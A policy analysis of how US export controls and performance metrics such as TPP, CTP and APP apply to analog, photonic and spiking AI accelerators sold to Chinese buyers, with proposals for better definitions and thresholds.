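| Chip-making (§ 744.23) | Any item under US jurisdiction | Work at a plant that makes advanced chips | That the item is for such work |
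| Military (§ 744.21) | Items on a special list, including 3A991 | A military use or user | The use or the user |
| Weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence | Any item under US jurisdiction | Either use, or a military-intelligence user | The use or the user |
| Entity List (§ 744.11) | Usually any item under US jurisdiction | A listed organisation is a party to the sale | Nothing about the use |
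| US persons (§ 744.6) | Activities, even with foreign items | Support for certain weapons, intelligence or chip-making work | That the activity supports such work |
| Letters from BIS | Whatever the letter describes | Receipt of the letter | Only what the letter says |
| Remote access (§ 744.24) | 3A090 and 4A090 items, except separate memory | A data centre serving Chinese companies above 12 million TPP | That the data centre will do so |

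Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer this awareness if a company consciously disregards the facts or wilfully avoids them. Not asking the customer therefore does not protect a sales manager who suspects that the accelerators are for a weapons laboratory. But if there are no warning signs, BIS's general guidance lets an exporter rely on what the customer says.

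### What counts as a supercomputer

The regulations define a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 double-precision (64-bit) petaflops or 200 single-precision (32-bit) petaflops within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. About 400 racks, each 4 feet wide, 4 feet deep and 6.5 feet high, would fill that volume.

GPUs reach this limit easily. An H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so roughly 1,500 of them count as a supercomputer. At 32 to a rack, they take up 47 racks.

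An analog cluster could be more powerful for AI and still not qualify. Suppose a company fills 313 racks with 10,000 of the purely analog chips from the section on TPP, each of which performs 600 TOPS on 8-bit inputs. The cluster performs 6 million TOPS, as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 3,000 H100s. But the analog chips have no floating-point units, so they don't count toward either limit. Only the ordinary processors in the cluster's 1,250 servers do. If those in each server perform 10 trillion 64-bit operations per second, the cluster has 12.5 petaflops, an eighth of the 64-bit limit.

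The definition more naturally refers to arithmetic that the hardware performs directly, but one could argue that the analog chips have floating-point capacity because software can build precise products out of imprecise ones. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, which split into three 8-bit pieces, so multiplying two such numbers takes nine small multiplications. Dividing the cluster's 6 million TOPS (6,000 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) by nine gives about 667 petaflops, well above 200. Programmers use this kind of method on digital chips, but it needs exact small products, which a noisy analog array cannot supply. Digital circuits would also have to add up the pieces and handle the exponents.

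The supercomputer control has much the same weakness as TPP. It can cover any type of chip, but only if the machine around the chip does floating-point arithmetic. Digital chips can have this problem too. Loihi 2 computes in fixed-point numbers, so the 1,152 chips in Hala Point add no petaflops of either kind, even though Intel rates the system at 20 petaops.

The Shanghai company's 12,000 accelerators would not make a supercomputer by themselves either. But the control also covers parts for a supercomputer, so the maker would need a licence for every accelerator if it knew the company planned to connect them to 1,500 H100s as a single system. This is realistic because companies such as Q.ANT present their photonic processors as co-processors for conventional chips.

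### Chip-making plants

Section 744.23 also requires a licence for any item if the exporter knows it will be used to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes advanced ones. For logic chips, "advanced" means made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors.

The photonic accelerators would need a licence if such a plant installed them to calculate the patterns on its lithography masks. It is less clear whether they would need one if the cloud company did these calculations for the plant in its own data centre, since the control concerns work at the plant. The sale as described involves neither, so it needs no licence on this ground.

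This control also has little bearing on China's ability to make analog and photonic hardware. A plant that makes only planar 28-nanometre analog chips does not count as advanced, even if its chips are very fast. Other rules may still restrict some of its equipment.

### Military uses and weapons

For China, the military control covers only certain items, including those classified under 3A991. The accelerator's classification therefore matters here, though it has almost no effect on an ordinary sale. The control would not cover an EAR99 item, which fits no entry on the control list.

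A military end use includes anything that contributes to developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items. A military end user can be an army, a national police force or a company whose work is intended to support military end uses. BIS publishes a list of military end users, but it is not exhaustive, so an exporter can't clear a buyer just by checking the list.

If the cloud company tells the maker that it will train a missile-guidance model, the maker needs a licence. If the company offers computing to the public and the army is one of many customers, whether the maker needs a licence depends on how much of the company's work is military and how much of that work the maker knows about.

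Separate controls on exports for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence cover any item under US jurisdiction, including EAR99 items. In May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement on how these controls apply to AI training. An exporter may need a licence to supply a data centre, even one outside China, if the exporter knows that the data centre will train a model for a company based in China and that the model is for one of these uses. BIS also warned US persons about helping with such training.

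BIS wrote the statement about advanced chips, meaning those in 3A090 and the computers that contain them. But the controls BIS was interpreting have no performance limit, so the same reasoning should apply to the photonic accelerator. The controls are hard to apply because the chip maker has little way of knowing whether a general language model will be used to write marketing copy or to summarise intercepted messages.

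### The Entity List and companies owned by listed ones

The Entity List avoids most of this difficulty because its licence requirements depend on who the buyer is. If the Shanghai company is on the list and its entry covers all items under US jurisdiction, as most entries do, the maker needs a licence to ship it even one accelerator, let alone 12,000. The requirement applies whether the company wants them for weapons or for recommending films. A committee of US agencies decides whether to list an organisation, based on whether specific facts give the committee reasonable cause to believe the organisation threatens national security or foreign policy.

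A company on the Entity List can still buy through a subsidiary that is not listed. BIS added Inspur Group, a large Chinese server and cloud company, to the list in March 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

BIS tried to fix this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organisations, counting their shares together. If one listed company owned 30% of the Shanghai buyer and another owned 25%, the total would be 55% and the maker would need a licence for the accelerators.

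BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to that truce. For now, the 55% buyer doesn't need a licence unless another control applies. If BIS lets the suspension expire in January, the same sale could need a licence even if the accelerator and the buyer's ownership haven't changed.

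BIS estimated that the one-year suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications. That seems low for a rule that covers subsidiaries worldwide, but many exporters would probably give up a sale rather than apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse. The number of applications may therefore be a poor measure of how much trade the rule would stop.

### Help from US persons, and letters to one company

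Section 744.6 restricts what US persons do, who include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States. They may need a licence to service or help deliver hardware that is outside US jurisdiction. For example, an American engineer at a German photonics company could need a licence to install its machines for Chinese military intelligence. The restrictions cover only certain activities, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, military intelligence and advanced chip-making. They do not cover ordinary cloud computing in Shanghai or work on a supercomputer as such.

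If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a restricted use, several of these controls also let it send the company a letter requiring a licence. The requirement applies even if the company suspected nothing.

End-use controls can restrict chips that fall below the performance limits. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP and performance density just below the limits for data-centre chips, but in April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to get a licence for sales to China because of the risk that the chips would go into a supercomputer there. The requirement also covered other Nvidia chips with the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. AMD disclosed a similar requirement for its MI308.

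BIS could send the photonic company such a letter without first deciding what an optical operation is. If it relied on the supercomputer control, it would have to cite a risk that someone would combine the accelerators with GPUs, since a purely photonic cluster probably wouldn't qualify as a supercomputer. It could also rely on the military controls. Few companies would contest the letter, and US law largely exempts these decisions from ordinary judicial review.

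A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor could still sell an identical accelerator and might not know the letter exists. Letters work well when two or three companies make all the relevant chips, as with GPUs, but less well when the makers are small start-ups that BIS may not have heard of.

### Subsidiaries abroad and rented computing

Delivery to the cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore wouldn't avoid the licence requirement for chips in 3A090. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirms that exporters need a licence to supply companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, wherever those companies are located.

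That requirement began in November 2023. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule moved part of it to another section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and BIS said it had not. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) advises exporters to find out who ultimately owns their customers, wherever those customers operate.

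But the guidance covers only 3A090, 4A090 and related items, so it doesn't apply to the accelerator. The Singapore subsidiary needs no licence on this ground, whoever owns it.

The company could also rent someone else's hardware over the internet. BIS had long allowed this. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014.

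The November 2026 rule narrows that position by controlling the hardware sent to the data centre. According to Morrison Foerster, the new § 744.24 requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that covered items will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or the other restricted places. Several sites count as one data centre if they share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips, and it still applies when a covered US chip is built into a foreign-made server.

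The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. Data centres that already supplied this much computing to the restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports.

The rule is an end-use control, but its application depends on whether an item is classified under 3A090 or 4A090. A Malaysian data centre could install all 12,000 photonic accelerators and rent them to the Shanghai company without a licence under § 744.24. Their combined 14.4 million TPP would exceed the threshold, but the accelerators are not covered items. If the data centre installed 900 H100s instead, its supplier would need a licence.

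The rule is harder to apply to a data centre with mixed hardware. Suppose it serves the company with 700 H100s, which provide about 11.1 million TPP, and 1,000 photonic accelerators, which add 1.2 million. If every processor counts towards the threshold, the accelerators push the data centre over it and the H100s need a licence. If only covered items count, the H100s don't need one. The accelerators wouldn't need a licence in either case. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so a photonics company or a data-centre operator could ask BIS to clarify which processors count.

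### Proof, enforcement and hardware from elsewhere

The maker needs no licence under any of these controls for the sale as first described, to an unlisted private company with ordinary customers. It would need one if the buyer were listed, if BIS sent a letter requiring one, or if the maker knew of a restricted use. Enforcing that last condition depends largely on what BIS can prove the maker knew.

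The case against Cadence, a US maker of chip-design tools, shows how much work it can take to enforce end-user controls. In July 2025, the company agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List. The university had bought under another name, and prosecutors found that employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was. The sales had ended four years before the plea. Without evidence of what those employees knew, a criminal case would have been much harder to bring.

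BIS also has few people to check what happens after delivery. In 2023, researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. It may have more now, but inspections in China still depend on the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation. An inspector checking for 3A090 chips can look for hardware that should not be there. For the photonic accelerator, the inspector would have to find out what customers run on it, and that workload can change within an hour.

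The November rule puts more of this work on companies by requiring data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate their customers' ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and other consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Both measures may help control GPUs but do little to control hardware outside 3A090.

Hardware designed and made abroad is the most serious gap. The Entity List and most other controls in part 744 apply only to items under US jurisdiction. A foreign-made accelerator sold to China can come under it in two main ways:

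- **US content.** More than 25% of its value consists of US parts that would themselves need a licence for China. If a photonic server costs €100,000 and contains €20,000 of such parts, it stays outside. Parts that need no licence for China, as is usual under 3A991, don't count at all.
- **US technology.** It is a direct product of certain US technology, software or equipment, and one of BIS's foreign direct product rules covers that product or buyer.

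Two of the direct product rules have the same problems as the performance numbers. The advanced computing rule covers foreign chips that meet the criteria in 3A090 and related entries, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept this rule in November. The supercomputer rule uses the same petaflop definition that the analog cluster fails to meet. A third rule, for certain organisations on the Entity List, is more useful because it can cover a foreign photonic chip of any speed if a foundry made it with US equipment. In October 2022, BIS applied this rule to 28 Chinese organisations, many of them involved in supercomputing or AI.

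BIS could write another direct product rule for photonic or analog processors, as it did for certain chip-making equipment in December 2024. But it would have to define the processors, and the rule would not affect a chip that a Chinese company designed and made without US technology. ACCEL's 180-nanometre electronics show that a Chinese foundry can make useful parts for such hardware with a very old process. Even if the foundry used American machines, BIS would struggle to police a sale from one company in Shanghai to another.

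For hardware made in Europe, the EU has its own catch-all clause, Article 4 of its 2021 dual-use regulation. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for military goods exported without permission. An exporter that is aware of such a use must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. This resembles BIS's letters and military controls, but Article 4 has no separate trigger for supercomputers, advanced chip-making or renting computing power to Chinese companies. It is also unclear whether the military trigger covers China, because the EU's 1989 arms embargo rests on a political declaration and the regulation refers to more formal decisions. If Q.ANT sold an unlisted photonic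 accelerator to the ordinary cloud company in Shanghai, it would probably need no authorisation unless the German authorities required it.

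## Metrics proposed for hardware of any kind

A performance metric that suits the hardware spares exporters and BIS most of the investigation that end-use controls require. A good metric should rise with a chip's usefulness for AI, and exporters should be able to calculate it before a sale. Designers shouldn't be able to lower a chip's score without making the chip worse, and different kinds of hardware that do the same work should score about the same.

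The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives a slightly different list, calling for a rating that is easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. Independence from software makes a score easier to check, but a chip's usefulness for AI depends heavily on software, so no metric is likely to satisfy both lists.

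### Composite theoretical performance

From 1991 to 2006, US controls on computers used composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The October 2001 *Commerce Control List* gives the method. For each computing element, usually an arithmetic unit, the exporter calculated:

TP = R × L, where L = 1/3 + WL/96

R is the element's rate and WL its word length in bits. L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 0.5 for 16-bit numbers and 0.42 for 8-bit numbers. The exporter then added up the elements, discounting each one after the fastest:

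CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

C was normally 0.75 for elements that shared memory. It also started at 0.75 for elements joined by data channels, but fell in steps to 0.30 for elements beyond the 256th, and slow links could lower it further. Two 40-MTOPS processors together scored 70 MTOPS if their link carried at least 20 megabytes per second, and 55 MTOPS if it carried 10.

CTP had a rule for almost any digital circuit, including a catch-all for "special logic processors" that used none of the listed arithmetic or logic operations. For these, the exporter multiplied the number of results per second by WL/64.

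CTP limits applied to digital computers, but the formula's catch-all comes closest to a rule for analog arrays. The 256-by-256 array from the section on the 2022 rule produces 256 results ten million times a second. With 8-bit numbers, it would score 320 MTOPS as a special logic processor. Counting the array's 655 billion multiplications per second instead would give a score of about 273,000 MTOPS. The limit in 2001 was 6,500 MTOPS, so the array would be far below the limit by the first count and about 42 times the limit by the second.

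Spiking chips would have had a different problem, because a note required exporters to leave out unusually fast operations on predetermined numbers, "for example, multiplication by 0 or 1", and almost all operations on a chip with binary spikes are of that kind.

BIS dropped CTP because it ranked ordinary computers badly. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP rated clusters of cheap processors as equal to vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and mattered more for national security. Counting operations on short numbers overstated some machines' scientific capability by up to a factor of two. Exporters sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details to calculate CTP, and even then experts had difficulty agreeing on the value. The Congressional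 Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* records similar complaints from industry, along with calls for a measure in teraflops.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), is much simpler:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

R is now a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point additions and multiplications, in trillions per second. It is multiplied by W, which is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, to give a score in weighted teraflops. One core of an AMD Opteron, a common server chip, had a peak rate of 5.2 billion operations per second and scored 0.00156. One processor of the NEC SX-8, a vector supercomputer, had a peak rate of 16 billion and scored 0.0144. Its peak rate was about three times the Opteron core's, but its score was about nine times as high.

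BIS based the weights on tests. It chose 0.9 for vector machines after looking at important applications and a standard supercomputer benchmark, and it called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of how non-vector machines compared. APP therefore reflects measured performance, but the government measured this once for each class of machine, so exporters only need a data sheet.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made sensible adjustments for unusual machines. Programmable chips (FPGAs) have no fixed arithmetic units, so BIS let makers rely on their experience of how many operations fit on the chip. In one Sun server, eight cores shared one floating-point unit and each had to wait 26 cycles between additions, so BIS counted 8/26 of an operation per cycle. The same approach would lower the rating of a photonic core whose converters can't keep up with it.

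A processor that can't do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic has an APP of zero. IBM's HERMES and Intel's Loihi 2 would therefore score zero, as would Lightmatter's Envise, at least on its 16-bit format. An H100 scores about 20. APP also mostly excludes the performance gained by linking processors over standard networks. A 10,240-processor SGI machine scored the same as one with 512 processors because ordinary links joined its 20 parts.

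APP, which measures 64-bit performance, still sets the limit for digital computers in 4A003, but it has become a poor measure of AI performance even among GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while their 64-bit performance doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years.

### A conversion factor for each kind of hardware

BIS's factor of 8 for analog operations is the only idea in this section that a regulator has applied to analog chips by name, but it does not account for a chip's precision.

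The government could choose the factor better by adapting APP's approach, although BIS designed APP's weights for supercomputers. It could run a few AI tasks on representative analog, photonic and spiking chips, then set one weight for each class. The weight for analog chips might be about 0.26, because HERMES's accurate mode runs at about a quarter of the chip's peak rate. The weight for spiking chips might be about 10, because TPP seemed to undervalue Loihi 2 roughly tenfold on one language model.

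Each of these weights comes from a single chip, and the next chip could be quite different. But computers with a weight of 0.3 also varied widely in efficiency, and APP has lasted twenty years. The more serious objection is that a weight has to multiply a number of operations, and someone would still have to decide whether a lens performs 100 million or 2 trillion.

### Weighting operations by effective bits

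A regulator could use each analog chip's measured precision instead of one factor for all analog chips. Shanbhag and Roy proposed a suitable measure, compute signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), for comparing in-memory chips, though not for export control. The result depends on the test signal, but BIS could specify that signal and have the independent laboratories that it already requires for some exports to China run the test.

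The result depends on the weighting formula as well as the measurement. The table gives the weight of one operation under three formulas, relative to an 8-bit operation.

| Formula | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTP: 1/3 + bits/96 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| TPP: bits | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Input bits × weight bits | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Under CTP's formula, a company that describes its 8-bit analog chip as a 4-bit one lowers the score by only 10%, so there would be little reason to dispute the chip's precision. This flatter weighting may also better reflect how useful a chip is for running trained models. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a test in which reducing the numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B from 16 bits to 8 changed its score for predicting text by only about 0.02%.

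But the choice of which mode to count matters more under a flat weighting. The bit-sliced chip from the section on bit length performs 6,400 trillion one-bit operations per second or 100 trillion 8-bit ones. Its one-bit mode scores 8 times as high as its 8-bit mode under TPP, and would score 53 times as high under CTP's formula. This is the inflation from short numbers that BIS complained about in 2006. TPP's weighting is probably the better compromise for chips with several modes, even though it leaves more room for dispute about chips with only one mode.

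### Measured speed on standard tasks

The most direct way to measure a chip's usefulness for AI is to run AI models on it. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, companies run the same models and usually must reach at least 99% of a reference accuracy. Its organisers wanted to help buyers compare products, so export control would be a new use for it.

*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) makes a related proposal for neuromorphic (brain-inspired) hardware. It argues that thresholds in floating-point operations can miss powerful event-driven systems, and that regulators could verify such systems' advantages by measuring time and energy per token. Its example is a test with a 3-billion-parameter language model, in which a neuromorphic system needed very roughly a hundredth of the H100's operations for comparable accuracy. The example is weaker than it sounds because the chip appears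 to be IBM's NorthPole, which is digital and does ordinary low-precision multiplications. An exporter could therefore calculate its TPP the same way as a GPU's.

Still, benchmarks have an advantage for hybrids because they can time the whole task, including the parts that stay digital. Suppose a model takes 100 seconds on a digital chip, 90 of them for matrix multiplication, and a photonic core does that part 100 times as fast. The total falls to 10.9 seconds, so the system is about 9 times as fast. A score based on the photonic core's peak rate would put the speedup at 100 times.

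The result depends on the task. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI Analog Chip Claimed To Be 3.7X Faster Than Nvidia's A100* reports a claim about ACCEL, the Tsinghua vision chip, that applies only to computer vision, and ACCEL can't run a language model. A regulator could choose several tasks and add up the times, which would leave a chip without a score if it couldn't finish one of them. But the regulator would also have to decide how many users the chip serves at once. Loihi 2 beat the H100 at generating text for one user but lost badly on a long prompt.

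Gaming the benchmark is a harder problem. Companies normally tune their software to do well in MLPerf, but a company that wants to avoid a licence benefits from a poor result. It could submit a slow program and let the customer install a faster one later. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted in 2006 that tuning can double an application's performance, and praised APP for not needing benchmarks.

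Even an honest benchmark result goes out of date as software improves. Gupta and colleagues argue that better software lets companies sidestep metrics such as TPP, and point out that Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large, a leading open model at the time, on Nvidia's H20, which was then exempt from controls. This objection applies to any fixed hardware limit, but a benchmark has the further disadvantage that the chip's own score changes. A regulator could use the best result anyone has published for the chip, which would stop a seller from hiding a good one, but an exporter might then need a licence for a chip it sold freely a few months earlier.

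### Several limits at once

Proposals in Congress mostly keep TPP and add other measurements. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) suggested a "rolling technical threshold" based on four parameters that BIS already uses. The proposal would allow sales of chips only slightly better than the best ones China can make in commercially relevant numbers, and would cap China's total computing power at 10% of the US total. A House bill from April 2026 drops the cap and limits exports to chips with at most 110% of the performance of China's best, using metrics that have not yet been set. Those metrics could include analog and photonic hardware, although the debate has been about GPUs.

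The SAFE CHIPS Act, a Senate bill, would cover a data-centre chip that exceeds any one of several limits. 3DTested's *Senators lobby for SAFE Chips Act* lists limits on TPP, performance density, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, and memory and interconnect bandwidth combined.

The H20 shows why memory belongs on the list. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes it as a powerful chip for running models. Running models has also become important for developing them, because companies use trained models to generate data for new ones. Arithmetic performance alone is also becoming a worse measure. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that GPU memory bandwidth doubles only about every 3.3 years. At that rate it grows roughly eightfold in a decade, while 16-bit performance grows about 130-fold.

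Before 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to its formula but decided against it. BIS explained that the alternatives to composite theoretical performance (CTP) either were hard to define or needed even more confidential data. The need for confidential data matters less now, because companies seeking case-by-case review for China must already report both bandwidth figures.

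A list of limits helps only partly with unconventional chips. Analog chips that keep their weights in place automatically pass a memory test, and their TPP is still debatable. The link limit works for any chip. If exceeding any single limit is enough for control, the link limit could sometimes settle a photonic processor's status by itself. Under that rule, a slow chip with fast links would also need a licence unless BIS set a minimum performance level, which would again require deciding how to count the chip's operations.

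### Power and energy

All computing hardware draws power, which a meter can measure whether it goes into transistors or lasers. Ansari discusses power monitoring as a way to detect large GPU clusters and estimate how many operations they perform. Training BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat of an undeclared data centre.

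Ansari's main reservation is that a power reading cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling. A worse objection for analog and photonic hardware is that low power consumption is the main reason to build it. Under a power limit, the full-size optical computer that Microsoft projects would count as nearly equal to one H100, despite having 200 times the TPP. If chips used a hundredth of the energy, a training run like BLOOM's would draw 1.5 kilowatts.

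*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* proposes measuring energy per token, which gives more efficient hardware a better score. But it doesn't measure how much work a machine can do, so a tiny chip in a hearing aid could score better than a data centre. A regulator would also need a measure of total speed. Power monitoring seems less useful for classifying chips than for checking data centres where inspectors already know what hardware is installed.

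### Naming a technology for a limited time

BIS can also control an item before it has a metric for it. Since 2012 it has been able to place an emerging item in a temporary class, 0Y521, while it works on a permanent entry. The listing lasts a year unless BIS extends it, and exporters need a licence for every country except Canada. In January 2020, BIS used the procedure for certain software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. It defined the software by its functions and set no performance limit.

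Nobody seems to have formally proposed this for photonic or analog processors, but it would suit a case where one worrying product appears suddenly. BIS could describe that product closely without needing a theory of optical computing. The time limit also makes the entry less likely to stay on the list for decades, the way 4A004 has.

The best argument against the listing is that it would mostly hurt American companies, since Germany's Q.ANT and Chinese firms could continue to sell their processors. CSIS's *Controlling Light* reports that the head of Sintone, a Beijing company, says China can make photonic chips at home because they don't require the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines China cannot buy. CSIS adds that the status of Sintone's production line is unclear. A temporary listing might still be worthwhile if an American company had a clear lead, since BIS could use the time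 to persuade allies to adopt the same control.

### Three chips under three metrics

The table uses figures from earlier sections. The second column multiplies peak TOPS by 8. The third uses each chip's actual precision and the speed at which it achieves that precision. For HERMES, these are a precision equivalent to 3- to 4-bit weights and the speed of its accurate mode. The last column applies MLPerf's 99% accuracy floor to the CIFAR-10 image test.

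| Chip | Fixed factor of 8 | Effective bits | CIFAR-10 accuracy relative to digital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HERMES (analog) | 505 | 48 to 64 | 99.1%, passes |
| Envise (photonic) | 524 | 1,048 | 97.8%, fails |
| Loihi 2 (spiking) | 5.3 | 5.3 | No comparable result |

HERMES and Envise score almost the same when the metric uses a fixed factor, but Envise scores at least 16 times as high when it uses effective bits. Part of that gap is an artefact of how the bits were determined. Envise's 16 bits come from the name of a number format, while the figure for HERMES comes from researchers' measurements of its errors. A company near a control limit could therefore avoid needing a licence by publishing a low measured precision.

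The accuracy test puts HERMES ahead of Envise, which would fail and get no speed score. That ranking also depends on whether retraining is allowed. HERMES's researchers trained their network with added noise to prepare it for the chip, whereas Envise ran its network without retraining. MLPerf's stricter division doesn't allow retraining, so neither result would count under its rules. If a regulator allowed it, Envise might pass too.

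Loihi 2 ranks last on every metric for which it has a score. Of these metrics, only single-user text generation would put it near the top, and the other two chips have no comparable figures. The lack of a common test is probably a bigger obstacle to benchmark-based controls than any of the theoretical objections.

### Whether to wait

Regulators could reasonably wait to address such hardware until somebody trains a large model on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that technical thresholds are always imperfect but still workable, citing 3A090 as a real example, and that international rules probably need to govern only the moving frontier of AI. The paper isn't about analog chips, but its reasoning suggests that hardware far behind the frontier can wait. None of the three chips in the table comes close to an H100 on a metric based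 on arithmetic.

A definition of optical computing written today could miss the designs that eventually matter and catch ones that don't. BIS wrote its 2023 rule with AI accelerators in mind, yet CSET's *A Growing Yard* finds that general-purpose processors also need licences if they exceed the limits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that US policy has yet to settle what the controls should achieve or how to measure their success. Loihi 2 hardly matters if the aim is to slow the training of frontier models, but TPP is the wrong metric even for digital hardware if the aim is to keep efficient chips out of drones.

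The history of CTP is the best argument against waiting. People were suggesting alternatives by 1999, but BIS did not replace the formula until 2006, after a government review and an agreement among the Wassenaar members, and seven years is a long time in AI. Definitions are also easier to agree on before companies' sales depend on them.

On balance, BIS has good reason to delay new performance limits but much less reason to delay definitions. Nobody knows what TPP a dangerous photonic processor would have, so a limit chosen now would be a guess. Deciding which bit length to use for a voltage, or whether fixed weights count, requires no forecast, and BIS could easily correct a poor choice while so few companies are affected.

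If BIS waits to change its rules, it also needs a way to tell when to act. Benchmarks would be more useful for this than for licensing, because a start-up seeking customers and investors wants to publish its best result. BIS could commit to reviewing its rules once any analog, photonic or spiking system came within, say, a factor of ten of a current GPU server on a standard language-model test.
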